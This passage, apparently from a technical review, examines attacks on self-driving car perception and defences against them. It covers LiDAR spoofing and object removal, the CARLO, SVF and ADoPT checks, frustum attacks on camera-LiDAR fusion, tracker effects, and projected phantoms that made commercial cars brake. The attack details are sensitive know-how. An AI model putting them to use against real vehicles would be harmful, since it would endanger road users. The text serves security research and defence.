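Suppose 2,000 beams point at the box around a nearby car. If the car is real, perhaps 1,900 stop at its surface and 100 pass through the windows or over the roof, so g is 5%. If an attacker has faked the car with 60 points, the other 1,940 beams continue to whatever is behind it, and g is 97%. If a real car is behind a van and 500 beams point at its box, 435 might stop at the van, 40 at the car and 25 behind both, so g is again 5%, even though the car has only 40 points.

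Points on the ground make real and false cars harder to distinguish with this faster check, so CARLO uses it to decide only the clear cases and passes the rest to the free-space check. Together, the two checks take an average of about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

With up to 200 points, the attack fooled the unprotected detectors more than 95% of the time. CARLO reduced this to below 9.5%, and the average success rate over fragments of all sizes to about 5.5%. Most of the remaining successes came from badly fitting boxes. At least 99.5% of the boxes that CARLO rejected were false, and the few real vehicles among them were all at least 40 metres away. Detection accuracy rose slightly because CARLO also rejected ordinary errors, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

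CARLO does not need false cars in the detector's training data. But Sun and colleagues set its thresholds using 600 simulated fragments, so they tuned the defence to the kind of attack they tested it on.

### Making the network use the sensor's view

The other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the network. It uses the front view, an image of the scene as the LiDAR sees it. If Δθ and Δφ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring beams, a point at (x, y, z) belongs in

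column = arctan(y / x) / Δθ

row = arctan(z / √(x² + y²)) / Δφ

with both numbers rounded down. Only the point's direction affects its place in this view. A van 10 metres away and a car hidden 10 metres behind it are far apart in a 3D grid, but they are neighbours in the front view, where a convolution can relate them. The points of a real nearby car also form a dense cluster there, while those of a sparse false car are scattered among points from the background.

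The attacks on MV3D and MVF showed that supplying the front view is not enough. When Sun and colleagues blanked out the front-view features in these two detectors, accuracy fell only slightly.

SVF makes the front view harder to ignore by processing it separately. A first network uses only this view to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. SVF attaches this probability to the point as a score and passes the augmented point cloud to an ordinary detector. Blanking out the scores lowered accuracy much more than blanking out the front view did in MV3D and MVF.

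The next table compares the three changes. Accuracy is average precision on KITTI's hard category. The figures for retraining come from attacks with 60 points, and the other success rates are averages over fragments of up to 200 points.

| Change | False cars in the detector's training | Attack success | Accuracy, PointPillars | Accuracy, PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | about 80% | 72.1 | 77.6 |
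| Retraining | yes | 70–80% | over 10% lower | over 10% lower |
| CARLO | no | 5.5% | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| SVF | no | 2.3% | 70.2 | 74.8 |

The SVF result is the strongest evidence in this group against the simple argument that gaps in training explain the weakness. The SVF detectors learned from the same KITTI scenes as the originals, with no false cars, so they had the same gap in training. The weakness nearly disappeared anyway, whereas filling the gap without changing the design left most of the weakness in place.

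SVF can resist a type of input absent from its training because recordings without attacks contain both dense clusters and scattered points in the front view, and its first network has to learn this difference to find real vehicles. Training therefore adjusts the weight on this cue. In the toy model of a spoofed car, the detector's response to a broken rule depended instead on a weight that training never adjusted.

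### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops an existing attack may fail once the attacker takes it into account, so Sun and colleagues designed attacks against CARLO and SVF specifically. The attack's sparse points cannot block many beams, so against CARLO they tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain fewer crossed cells. Against SVF, they tried to raise the first network's scores for the false points.

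Neither attack worked. The average score of a false car never reached 0.2 in SVF's first network, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. But both attacks could only shift or rotate a fragment as a whole. Sun and colleagues say this is why the attack on CARLO hardly changed the size of the box. An attacker who can adjust points individually has more options, and the tests do not show how well either defence would resist such an attacker. Sun and colleagues say that neither defence comes with a guarantee.

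They also could not run the earlier optimised attack on a complete SVF version of Apollo, because they had no way to retrain Apollo on KITTI. Instead, they gave SVF's first network the points that had fooled Apollo, and it scored them below 0.08. This is good evidence that the old points fail, but weaker evidence that points optimised against both parts of SVF together would fail.

### The same checks on another dataset

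CARLO did much worse when another team tested it on recordings from nuScenes, whose LiDAR has 32 beams. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared it with 3D-TC2, a defence that predicts each object's movement and looks for boxes that do not fit the prediction. The team counted how many frames each defence flagged in recordings where the developers of 3D-TC2 had inserted false objects that a person could recognise, each with up to 200 points.

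| Defence | Frames without an attack | False car | False cyclist | False pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

CARLO flagged frames with a false car hardly more often than frames without one. Part of the difference from the KITTI result comes from counting frames instead of boxes. If CARLO wrongly rejected 3% of real boxes and a frame contained 20 of them, it would flag 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, of clean frames. Counting frames does not explain why it missed so many false cars. Cho and colleagues blame loosely fitting or false boxes, since both of CARLO's checks depend on where the detector draws the box. False objects with a fuller shape may also have let fewer beams through than the fragments for which Sun and colleagues set the thresholds.

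In a further test with sparse false cars, CARLO flagged 54.4% of attacked frames and 47.9% of clean ones. The attack fooled the detector less than 21% of the time, so most attacked frames had no false box for CARLO to reject. The low 54.4% rate is therefore weak evidence of how well CARLO recognises false boxes.

A defence may not carry over between detectors either. 3D-TC2 flagged 95% of the false cyclists with PointPillars but only 46% with SECOND. Both versions received the same false points and applied the same rule, so the difference must come from the boxes the detectors produced.

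Cho and colleagues' own method, ADoPT, doesn't use boxes. It estimates how each point moved between recent frames, shifts the old points to where they should be now and merges them with the new frame. It then groups nearby points into clusters. A cluster made only of new points has no match in the earlier frames, which suggests that someone injected it. ADoPT flagged more than 85% of attacked frames and less than 10% of clean ones. It calculates motion separately for each pair of frames, so it needs no training examples of real or fake objects.

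This check should be most useful in the first moments of an attack, because a false car that persists will eventually have a history too, unless the system excludes suspicious points from its record of earlier frames. A real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also has no history at first, and ADoPT has to avoid flagging such cases as attacks.

### A learned check on parts of a car

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising “Wraith”*, argue that fixed rules cannot capture how many points a real car should have, since even a nearby car returns few if something hides most of it. Their defence instead divides the space inside a reported box into vertical columns and trains a small network, the local objectness predictor, to estimate whether the points in each column belong to a real object. If the network judges that most columns do not, the defence deletes the box.

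The training labels come from ordinary recordings, where hand-drawn boxes show which columns overlap a real object. The input includes each point's distance, which many detectors leave out or make little use of. Like SVF, the predictor can therefore learn how point density depends on distance without any examples of false cars.

Xiao and colleagues tested the defence with PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN on three kinds of attack. It removed at least 70% of the false cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% with a similar loss of accuracy. The earlier defence's result is far below what Sun and colleagues reported for CARLO and SVF, which suggests that results for these defences depend heavily on the attack, the settings and who runs the test. Xiao and colleagues describe their test against attackers who adapt to the defence as preliminary.

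Deleting boxes will sometimes remove a real car. Xiao and colleagues argue that a driving system can tolerate this because of how it tracks objects. In a common camera-based system running at 30 frames per second, the tracker adds an object after 6 consecutive detections (0.2 seconds) and drops one only after 60 frames without a match (2 seconds). An occasional wrong deletion would therefore have no effect, but the tracker would add a false car that survived for 0.2 seconds. The argument does not cover a real car that the defence rejects in every frame, for example because it has an unusual shape.

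### Complete false cars and erased real ones

CARLO and SVF work because the attacker can't inject enough points to imitate a real car convincingly. Sun and colleagues assumed a maximum of 200 points and expected their defences to fail at around 1,500, when a false car starts to match a real one on everything the defences check. Sato and colleagues have since injected thousands of points at chosen distances into one LiDAR, the VLP-16.

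In the earlier example, a false car of 60 points let 1,940 of 2,000 beams pass. If the attacker can supply 1,900 points and each replaces the real echo from its direction, only 100 points remain behind the box. The share g falls from 97% to 5%, the same as for the real car. The false points now also form a dense cluster in the front view. Sun and colleagues accept that no detector could then use the point cloud to distinguish the false car from a real one, and they suggest that the vehicle brake hard. Braking is the safe choice if the car might be real, but it is also what the attacker wanted.

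Checks for sparse or scattered objects would fail on a sensor like the VLP-16, but they may still be useful on LiDARs with random timing. On those sensors, an attacker can inject many points but cannot arrange them into a car.

None of these checks helps against removal attacks. CARLO and the predictor from Xiao and colleagues can only delete boxes, and SVF scores points, but an erased car has no box or points to check. Pulse fingerprinting protects the measurement itself, but Sato and colleagues overcame it on real hardware with their later removal attack, which they adapted to the defense.

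Other attacks get around particular defences by violating their assumptions. A mirror can misdirect the LiDAR's own pulses, so the echoes carry the correct fingerprint. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents a defence against this. Other checks, such as Shadow-Catcher, test whether a reported object has a region without points behind it, like the shadow a real object would cast. Attackers may be able to exploit shadows too, since *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) presents a physical attack that uses them, along with a defence.

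A fake car that accurately imitates a real one can still conflict with what a camera records, but Khan and colleagues list the lack of defences that check sensors against one another as one of the main gaps in the field.

### Pasted cars in ordinary training

Zhang and colleagues suggest that many detectors are trained on examples resembling an injected car, contrary to the assumption made so far. They attribute this to ground-truth sampling, the standard routine that pastes labelled objects from one scene into another to give the detector more examples.

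The pasted car may stand where a real one could not have returned those points. For example, it may show only the corner that was visible behind a van, even though the new scene has no van. This is almost the same operation as the injection attack, except that the car is labelled as real during training. In the toy model, the weight on a broken rule would otherwise stay at its random starting value, but each pasted car would push it upwards, towards accepting the violation.

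If this is right, false cars transfer between detectors because the detectors learned the same error from a training routine their developers share, not because they all lack the same training data, as the original argument held. This could also help to explain why Sun and colleagues' retraining achieved so little. If their training used the routine, the detectors saw some inserted fragments that counted as cars and others that did not.

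Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that they "trace this vulnerability" to ground-truth sampling, but their evidence is indirect. They considered two explanations for why more accurate detectors accepted more false vehicles. One was the objects that ground-truth sampling pastes into training scans. The other was memory, since a false vehicle that enters a detector's record of past frames could affect later predictions. To separate the two explanations, they built a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking and added it to the start of PHiM, a detector that processes a LiDAR scan sector by sector.

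The module predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied and averages this prediction with the current observation. It then discards the parts in which it has little confidence, before the detector looks for objects. In five of six settings, PHiM accepted more false vehicles with the module than without it, even though one might expect such a filter to remove them.

| False vehicle | Points | PHiM | PHiM with memory module |
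|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace with the car | 100–200 | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Keeps pace with the car | 300–500 | 18.9% | 20.9% |
| Keeps pace with the car | 500–1,000 | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| Fixed place | 100–200 | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Fixed place | 300–500 | 24.4% | 30.2% |
| Fixed place | 500–1,000 | 31.7% | 32.3% |

The average increase was 2.4 percentage points. The module also raised accuracy on unaltered data from 49.0 to 54.3 and reduced the success of removal at all six sector widths, by up to 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues reason that errors cannot have built up over time, because the module works within a single frame and filters the input first. They conclude that this supports the explanation based on pasted objects.

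That conclusion doesn't follow from this comparison, because ruling out one of two explanations supports the other only if there are no more. The module could also have raised the injection rate by making PHiM more accurate. A more accurate detector finds more vehicles and places its boxes better, and the false vehicles are close copies of real ones that count as accepted only if the box fits tightly. A detector that requires less evidence before reporting an object would also accept more false vehicles and miss fewer real ones.

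The experiment also did not vary ground-truth sampling, the routine it was meant to test. Zhang and colleagues describe no difference in this sampling between the two versions of PHiM. If both versions used it, it could explain the increase only if it affected the version with memory more strongly, which the experiment did not measure.

The increase is also small for the amount of data. To save time, the researchers trained both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested them on a fifth of the benchmark, or 39 of its 195 drives. Each drive has about three attack periods with one false vehicle each, which makes roughly 120 different vehicles per setting. A change of 3 percentage points therefore corresponds to about four vehicles. Testing both versions on the same vehicles makes the comparison more precise than using two separate samples would, but retraining with new random starting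 weights could well change the differences.

### What is known about switching the routine off

A direct test would train the same detector with and without ground-truth sampling and then attack both versions. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test in the main text or appendices. Two other studies come closer to isolating the effect of ground-truth sampling, but they measured ordinary accuracy and did not test spoofing.

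*An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) tested detectors on datasets they weren't trained on. Ground-truth sampling, which pastes labeled objects from other training scans into a scene, lowered accuracy for some classes, including cars when detectors were trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes. Pasting in some objects from a different dataset, recorded with a different vertical field of view, recovered the lost accuracy. Pasted objects can therefore teach a detector details of one sensor that don't hold for others. This makes it more plausible that they also teach it to accept physical violations, but doesn't show that they do.

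Some versions of the routine paste objects at random distances, so a sparse distant car may end up close to the sensor. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) warns that a network could then learn that point density has nothing to do with distance. Sun and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they moved distant cars to an open spot nearby. The paper's own method avoids the problem by rotating each object around the sensor, which changes its direction but keeps its distance.

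Comparing these versions of the routine would be more informative than simply switching it off. Researchers could train one copy of a detector without pasted objects, one with objects pasted at random distances and one with objects rotated around the sensor. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the copy trained with random distances should be the most likely to accept distant cars that have been moved. The copy trained with rotated objects should be better at rejecting those, but could still accept hidden cars moved into the open, because rotation can separate a car from the van in front of it. To rule out a general difference in accuracy, researchers would have to set each copy's threshold so that all three find the same share of real cars before the attack. If all three then accepted false cars equally often, pasted objects would not explain the weakness.

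## Tests on sensor fusion and commercial vehicles

A vehicle on the road rarely acts on one detector's output for one frame. It may combine LiDAR with cameras, follow objects over time and compare them with a map before it brakes. Each of these steps can stop an attack that has fooled a detector, so a weakness common to many research models may have no effect on a complete vehicle. There is less evidence on complete systems than on detectors. Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed test attacks on one sensor in isolation, and few test attacks on the step that combines sensors.

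### How a second sensor can expose a false object

Late fusion projects each LiDAR box into the camera image and checks whether a camera box overlaps it. A fake car made only of laser points has no overlapping camera box.

Early fusion attaches image information to each laser point before a single detector looks for objects. The points of a false car then carry the image features of an empty road, which the detector could treat as evidence against a car. However, recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any cases where the laser detects a car and the camera shows an empty road, so training does little to teach the detector to use this evidence. The disagreement between sensors is itself an impossible combination missing from the training data, so the argument about gaps in training applies to it too.

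With late fusion, the designer has to choose a rule for when the detectors disagree. Suppose a spoofed car fools the LiDAR detector 80% of the time, and the camera detector mistakenly reports a car at the same spot 2% of the time. Each detector misses 5% of real cars, and all these errors are independent.

| Outcome | System requires both sensors | System accepts either sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the spoofed car | 1.6% | 80.4% |
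| Misses a real car, no attack | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Misses a real car erased from the LiDAR data | 100% | 5% |

Requiring both sensors to detect a car almost eliminates false cars, but an attacker can then hide a real car by erasing it from one sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes real cars harder to hide and false cars easier to inject. Detectors that needed less evidence showed the same trade-off between injection and removal.

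A second sensor offers no protection unless the system uses it to check the first. LoGoNet didn't use its camera images this way, so it missed vehicles that had been erased from the lidar data but were still visible in the images.

### False points that the camera contradicts

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared eight perception algorithms, five of which use both camera and LiDAR. The team first repeated the attack by Sun and colleagues, placing the points of partly hidden cars 5 to 8 metres ahead regardless of what the camera recorded.

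| Algorithm | Sensors | Design | Success of simple spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | vertical columns | high from 60 points |
| PointRCNN | LiDAR | individual points | high from 60 points |
| PIXOR | LiDAR | view from above | high from 60 points |
| Frustum PointNet | both | camera boxes guide the 3D search | generally under 5% |
| Frustum ConvNet | both | camera boxes guide the 3D search | generally under 5% |
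| AVOD | both | merges learned features | generally under 5% |
| EPNet | both | merges learned features | vulnerable |
| Apollo | both | merges finished detections | not part of this test |

Two of the three resistant algorithms, Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet, resist the attack because they first find objects in the camera image and then search for laser points only in the matching directions. They never process the laser points of a spoofed car that lies outside every bounding box in the image, so they can ignore it without having learned anything about spoofing.

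EPNet merges learned features, as AVOD does, but was still vulnerable to false points. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its many false detections, which make up nearly 40% of its output on unaltered KITTI data. It produces 2.2 times as many false detections as AVOD. Some of its apparent failures under attack may therefore be errors it would have made anyway. The general type of fusion is a poor predictor of how well an algorithm resists false points.

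### False points in line with a real car

One camera measures the direction of an object but not its distance. If f is the focal length in pixels, an object of width W at distance Z appears in the image with a width of

w = f W / Z

With f = 700 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away is 63 pixels wide in the image. At 27 metres it would be about 47 pixels wide, and its height would shrink in proportion. If the two boxes have the same centre, their overlap is (20 / 27)², or 0.55. A late-fusion rule that requires an overlap of at least 0.5 would therefore match the camera's box for the real car with a LiDAR box seven metres too far away.

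Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this ambiguity with what they call the frustum attack. The frustum is the pyramid-shaped region that extends from the camera through the edges of an object's box in the image. The attack puts false points in this region, in front of or behind a real car, so the camera records a car in the same direction as the points.

They simulated the attack only on KITTI cars that each algorithm had detected without it, so ordinary misses didn't count as successes. For each car, they tried many combinations of distance and number of points, with up to 200 points. This produced about 11 million altered scenes for each of the first seven algorithms in the table, or over 75 million in total.

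For real cars 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination produced a false car on every algorithm in nearly 100% of cases. For cars 35 metres away, at least one combination made the algorithm miss the real car in about half of cases, except on EPNet.

These percentages can be close to 100% even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 300 would succeed 95% of the time. Attempts on the same car are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration. An attacker who doesn't know which combination will work can't try them all on a passing vehicle. On AVOD, the success rate for individual settings rose with the distance of the real car and fell to almost zero when the false points were very close to it, because the algorithm then merged the two into one object.

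In one example, the researchers added 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind a real car that had returned 238 points. Frustum PointNet reported the car at the false position and nothing at the true one. The model allows only one object per camera box, so an added object can replace a real one.

Random clusters worked about as well as the points of a partly hidden car. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues' result, in which 100 random patterns produced no obstacle in Apollo. In a fusion algorithm, the camera already supplies the evidence that the object is a car, and the laser points mainly supply its position, so the shape of the cluster matters less.

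This explanation can't apply to the three LiDAR-only algorithms. Distance may matter for them, since a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns about 29 at 50 metres, and a loose cluster may resemble a distant car. The measure also counts a car as vulnerable if any combination works, which could hide a difference between random clusters and car shapes.

The attack type transferred across seven algorithms, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not test whether the same false points fooled several of them. The fusion algorithms share a weakness partly because of the limits of a single camera. The camera shows a real car in the direction of the false points, so even a model that had learned to detect disagreement between its sensors would find little.

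The attack also got past physical checks designed for simpler spoofing. Between 92% and 100% of successful attacks still worked against CARLO, which looks for beams that pass through a reported car. A real car in front of the false points blocks most of those beams. SVF, a network that first processes the sensor's front view, failed to stop 90% of attacks because the false points lie in the same directions as a genuine object.

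CARLO can also create a new weakness, because it assumes that measurements elsewhere in the scene are genuine. If false points appear behind a real car, CARLO counts them as evidence that beams passed through the car and can delete it. With 200 false points, this happened to more than 40% of real cars 50 metres away.

### What tracking over time changes

A tracker links detections from successive frames and estimates how each object moves. It can reject a false car that appears only briefly. If a tracker requires six detections in a row and an attack fools the detector in 50% of frames, independently, the chance that the attack fools the detector in all of any six consecutive frames is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. At 90% per frame, it is 53%. Success rates for individual frames can therefore overstate an attack's effect on a vehicle, although a longer attack has more chances to produce six in a row.

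Trackers also compare each new position with a prediction. Many use a Kalman filter, a method that estimates position and speed from noisy measurements. If a measurement differs from the prediction by z and the expected standard deviation is s, the tracker calculates

d² = z² / s²

and rejects the measurement if d² is too large. In one dimension, a limit that accepts 99% of genuine measurements is d² = 6.63, or about 2.6 standard deviations. With s = 0.5 metres, the tracker accepts a car within 1.3 metres of its predicted position and rejects one that suddenly jumps by 10 metres. A false car that moves smoothly satisfies the same test.

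Hallyburton and colleagues built such a tracker on top of Frustum PointNet and examined two cases with no more than 65 false points per frame. In the first, the victim's car and another car stood 35 metres apart at an intersection. Over two seconds, they inserted ten clusters behind the other car at changing distances. The algorithm and tracker accepted eight, and the resulting track predicted a collision in just over one second.

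In the second, both vehicles were travelling at the same speed on a motorway, and the tracker already had a reliable estimate for the car in front. Five clusters in one second were enough to make that car appear to accelerate away. A cruise control system that relied on this track would speed up towards the real car.

These two chosen scenes show that a tracker doesn't necessarily stop an attack, but they can't show how often a tracker would stop one. The test of Apollo was also a single case. The researchers recorded a drive in a simulator, added false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it and replayed the resulting control commands. Apollo braked hard for an object that was not there. The researchers could not test other evasive manoeuvres because this version of Apollo could hardly perform any.

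The physical test showed only that a spoofer could place points at controlled distances in line with a real car. The sensor was a VLP-16, which Sato and colleagues later found unusually easy to spoof, and both it and the spoofer were stationary. On some newer LiDARs, random pulse timing scatters false points over many metres, which should make it much harder to cluster them at a chosen distance.

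### A false object in both sensors

If an attacker could create a matching object in the camera image and the point cloud, the data from the two sensors would be consistent. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this on 400 KITTI scenes. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and the points of a similar object at the matching position in the point cloud, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a detection of the right class near the intended position with a confidence above 0.5.

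| False object | Scenes | Detected | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 (88%) | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 (83%) | 0.56 |

The overall success rate was 85.5%. The researchers altered both kinds of data in software and used no projector, laser or vehicle. A real attacker would have to deceive two sensors at once and keep the false object aligned in both while the vehicle moved, and the result doesn't show whether anyone could do this.

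Khan and Hasan's study is also weak evidence about fusion. Its detector, PointPillars, normally processes only LiDAR points. They describe a pipeline that first attaches image features to the points, but they report no test in which only the image or only the point cloud was altered. Sun and colleagues had already fooled PointPillars more than 80% of the time by adding sparse false cars to the LiDAR data, without changing any camera image. The inserted picture may therefore have contributed nothing.

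To separate the two effects, a test could run the same scenes under four conditions: no false object, a false object in the image only, one in the point cloud only, and one in both. If the detector accepted 85% of the false objects in each of the last two conditions, the camera would have made no difference. If it accepted 5% with the point cloud alone altered and 85% with both altered, the agreement between sensors would explain the attack's success.

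The pedestrians' median confidence was also 0.56, so at least half of the 166 detections would disappear if the system required 0.6. The false objects were replayed copies of real ones, so success with them provides little evidence about shared gaps in training.

### Published attacks on production cars

The best evidence on cars sold to the public concerns traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four production cars. These attacks change what a camera records, for example to make the system overlook a sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' perception models, so the attacks had to transfer from research models.

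Only 2 of 30 attack set-ups worked, a rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. The two that worked were highly reliable, so published attacks can transfer to commercial products, but success on research models poorly predicted which ones would.

Each set-up had only three runs. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would fail all three in one case out of eight, so one failed set-up is weak evidence by itself. But if all 30 set-ups had a true rate of 50%, only about four would fail every time, on average. Chance can't explain the gap between 6.7% and 51.6%. If the set-ups are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the share that work is about 1% to 22%. They involved only four cars, so the uncertainty about cars in general is larger.

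Three of the four cars kept a recognised sign in memory until they had passed the place where it applied, even if the camera no longer detected it. This makes sense for objects that don't move. The detectors with memory that Zhang and colleagues tested relied mostly on the newest frame instead, which is more useful for finding a moving vehicle.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. Suppose the camera examines a sign in n frames as the car approaches. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability

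pⁿ

If another attack creates a false sign in each frame with probability q, the system records it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 20 frames were independent, an attack that hides the sign 95% of the time in each frame would hide it in all 20 only 36% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign in 5% of frames would produce at least one 64% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because the same sign in the same light tends to produce the same error again, so the effect of using many frames will usually be smaller.

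Wang and colleagues developed measures of attack success that account for this memory. When they used them to re-examine earlier attacks, some of the original papers' conclusions no longer held. An attack that looks stronger in single frames may be weaker on a car if it fails at distances where the system can recognise and remember the sign.

If a system remembers signs, hiding a sign is harder than faking one, since a single correct recognition can undo the attack. This reverses the usual advantage of removal attacks, which carried over to more LiDARs than injection attacks did because almost any wrong distance can remove a point.

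Memory doesn't explain every failed attack, because the fourth car resisted them all without showing any sign of it. Its perception model might have read the altered signs correctly, or it might have made errors that a later filter discarded. The test can't show which happened.

### Projected signs and people

Attacks that imitate a familiar object had earlier succeeded on commercial systems. *MobilBye* (2019) reports that a projector could make Mobileye, a widely used driver-assistance system, accept false traffic signs. Its researchers doubted that an optimised attack was needed to fool such a system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that signs altered by an optimised attack, prepared without access to the target's model, consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. It describes this as the first successful physical attack of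 its kind on a commercial classifier. Because the result comes from one system, it is compatible with the low success rate that Wang and colleagues found across several.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested what they call phantoms, flat images of an object that appear for a fraction of a second. A Tesla Model X, tested with two generations of Tesla's hardware, and a Mobileye 630 both treated phantoms as real. A road sign hidden in an advertisement on a digital billboard made Tesla's driver-assistance system stop the car suddenly.

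According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises a *Wired* article on the work, a phantom had to appear for 0.42 seconds to affect the Tesla and 0.125 seconds to affect the Mobileye. At 30 frames per second, that would be about 13 and 4 frames. Any filter the systems had against brief detections was too short to stop these images.

A projected stop sign looks to a camera much like a real one, so a model trained on real signs should recognise it. The attack is closer to replaying a familiar object than to presenting an unfamiliar input, so its success on two makers' products doesn't require their models to share an unusual weakness. The phantom lacks depth, which the camera model may not measure.

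The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which might have revealed that the image was flat. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers suspected that the car used a "better safe than sorry" policy, treating an object in the camera image as real even if its depth sensors did not confirm it. In the earlier late-fusion example, this would mean accepting a detection from either sensor. Such a rule makes the car less likely to miss a real person but more likely to brake for a picture of one. The researchers inferred the policy from the car's behaviour and could not inspect its software.

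Nassi and colleagues tested products that were on the road by 2020. Later changes to cameras, models or filtering could have made phantoms more or less effective, and only a retest on current vehicles would show whether they still work.

Phantoms, which are images that imitate a real object, fooled both products, while most of the published sign attacks in the 2024 study failed on the four cars. This resembles the difference between car shapes and optimised points in attacks on LiDAR detectors. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the cars and years differed, and Nassi and colleagues set out to demonstrate a weakness while Wang and colleagues measured how broadly existing attacks worked.

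### Recent tests on vehicles and hardware

Work from 2026 includes more tests on physical hardware, mostly on research platforms. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) examines disturbances that involve no attacker, such as bad weather, poor light and sensor noise. The researchers tested a camera-based driving model and a LiDAR-based system with recorded data, on the vehicle's own computer and in a real autonomous vehicle. The results differed clearly between these three setups and between camera and LiDAR.

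The accuracy a model loses when attacked on recorded data doesn't determine how the vehicle will drive, because a recording doesn't react to errors. On a moving vehicle, a wrong steering command changes the next image, and the model's response to that image may correct the mistake or make it worse.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports attacks on a physical research platform in standardised 13-second runs. A ResNet-18 network, one of the designs in the earlier image experiments, predicts the steering from camera images. The attacks include altered images, changes to the surroundings and interference with the control software. Researchers can access the model and its timing on this platform, which they can't do on production cars, but it lacks the other sensors and filters that a production car may have.

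Tests on commercial components lie between these platforms and complete production cars. For example, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used repeating patterns to mislead two commercial stereo cameras. They showed that an error can occur in a product, but did not show how a car with additional sensors would respond.

### Why failures on products are hard to explain

An outside tester usually sees only a production car's final output, such as a dashboard symbol or braking, which makes it hard to tell why an attack failed. The perception model may have been correct throughout. It may have been wrong in a few frames that the tracker filtered out, or wrong in every frame but overridden by data from another sensor or a map. The printed or projected input may also not have reached the camera as intended.

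These explanations have different consequences for the argument from gaps. If the model processed the input correctly, it did not share the research models' weakness. If a tracker discarded the model's error, the weakness did transfer but did not affect the car, and an attack that produced longer or better-timed errors might succeed on the same model.

Successful attacks are also hard to interpret because manufacturers keep their models and training data secret. A tester can't tell whether two products failed because they lacked the same training examples, learned the same cue or contained software from the same supplier. Treating each car as an independent result can also overstate the evidence for transfer, since several car models may use the same supplier's recognition system.

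The missing evidence is a record of the perception model's raw detections, before tracking and fusion. With manufacturers' cooperation, researchers could replay the same attacked scene to several commercial models and record both the raw detections and the final driving decisions. Runs without the attack would measure the ordinary error rate. Comparing raw detections across models would show whether they fail on the same inputs, and comparing those detections with the driving decisions would show how many of the failures the rest of the vehicle corrects.
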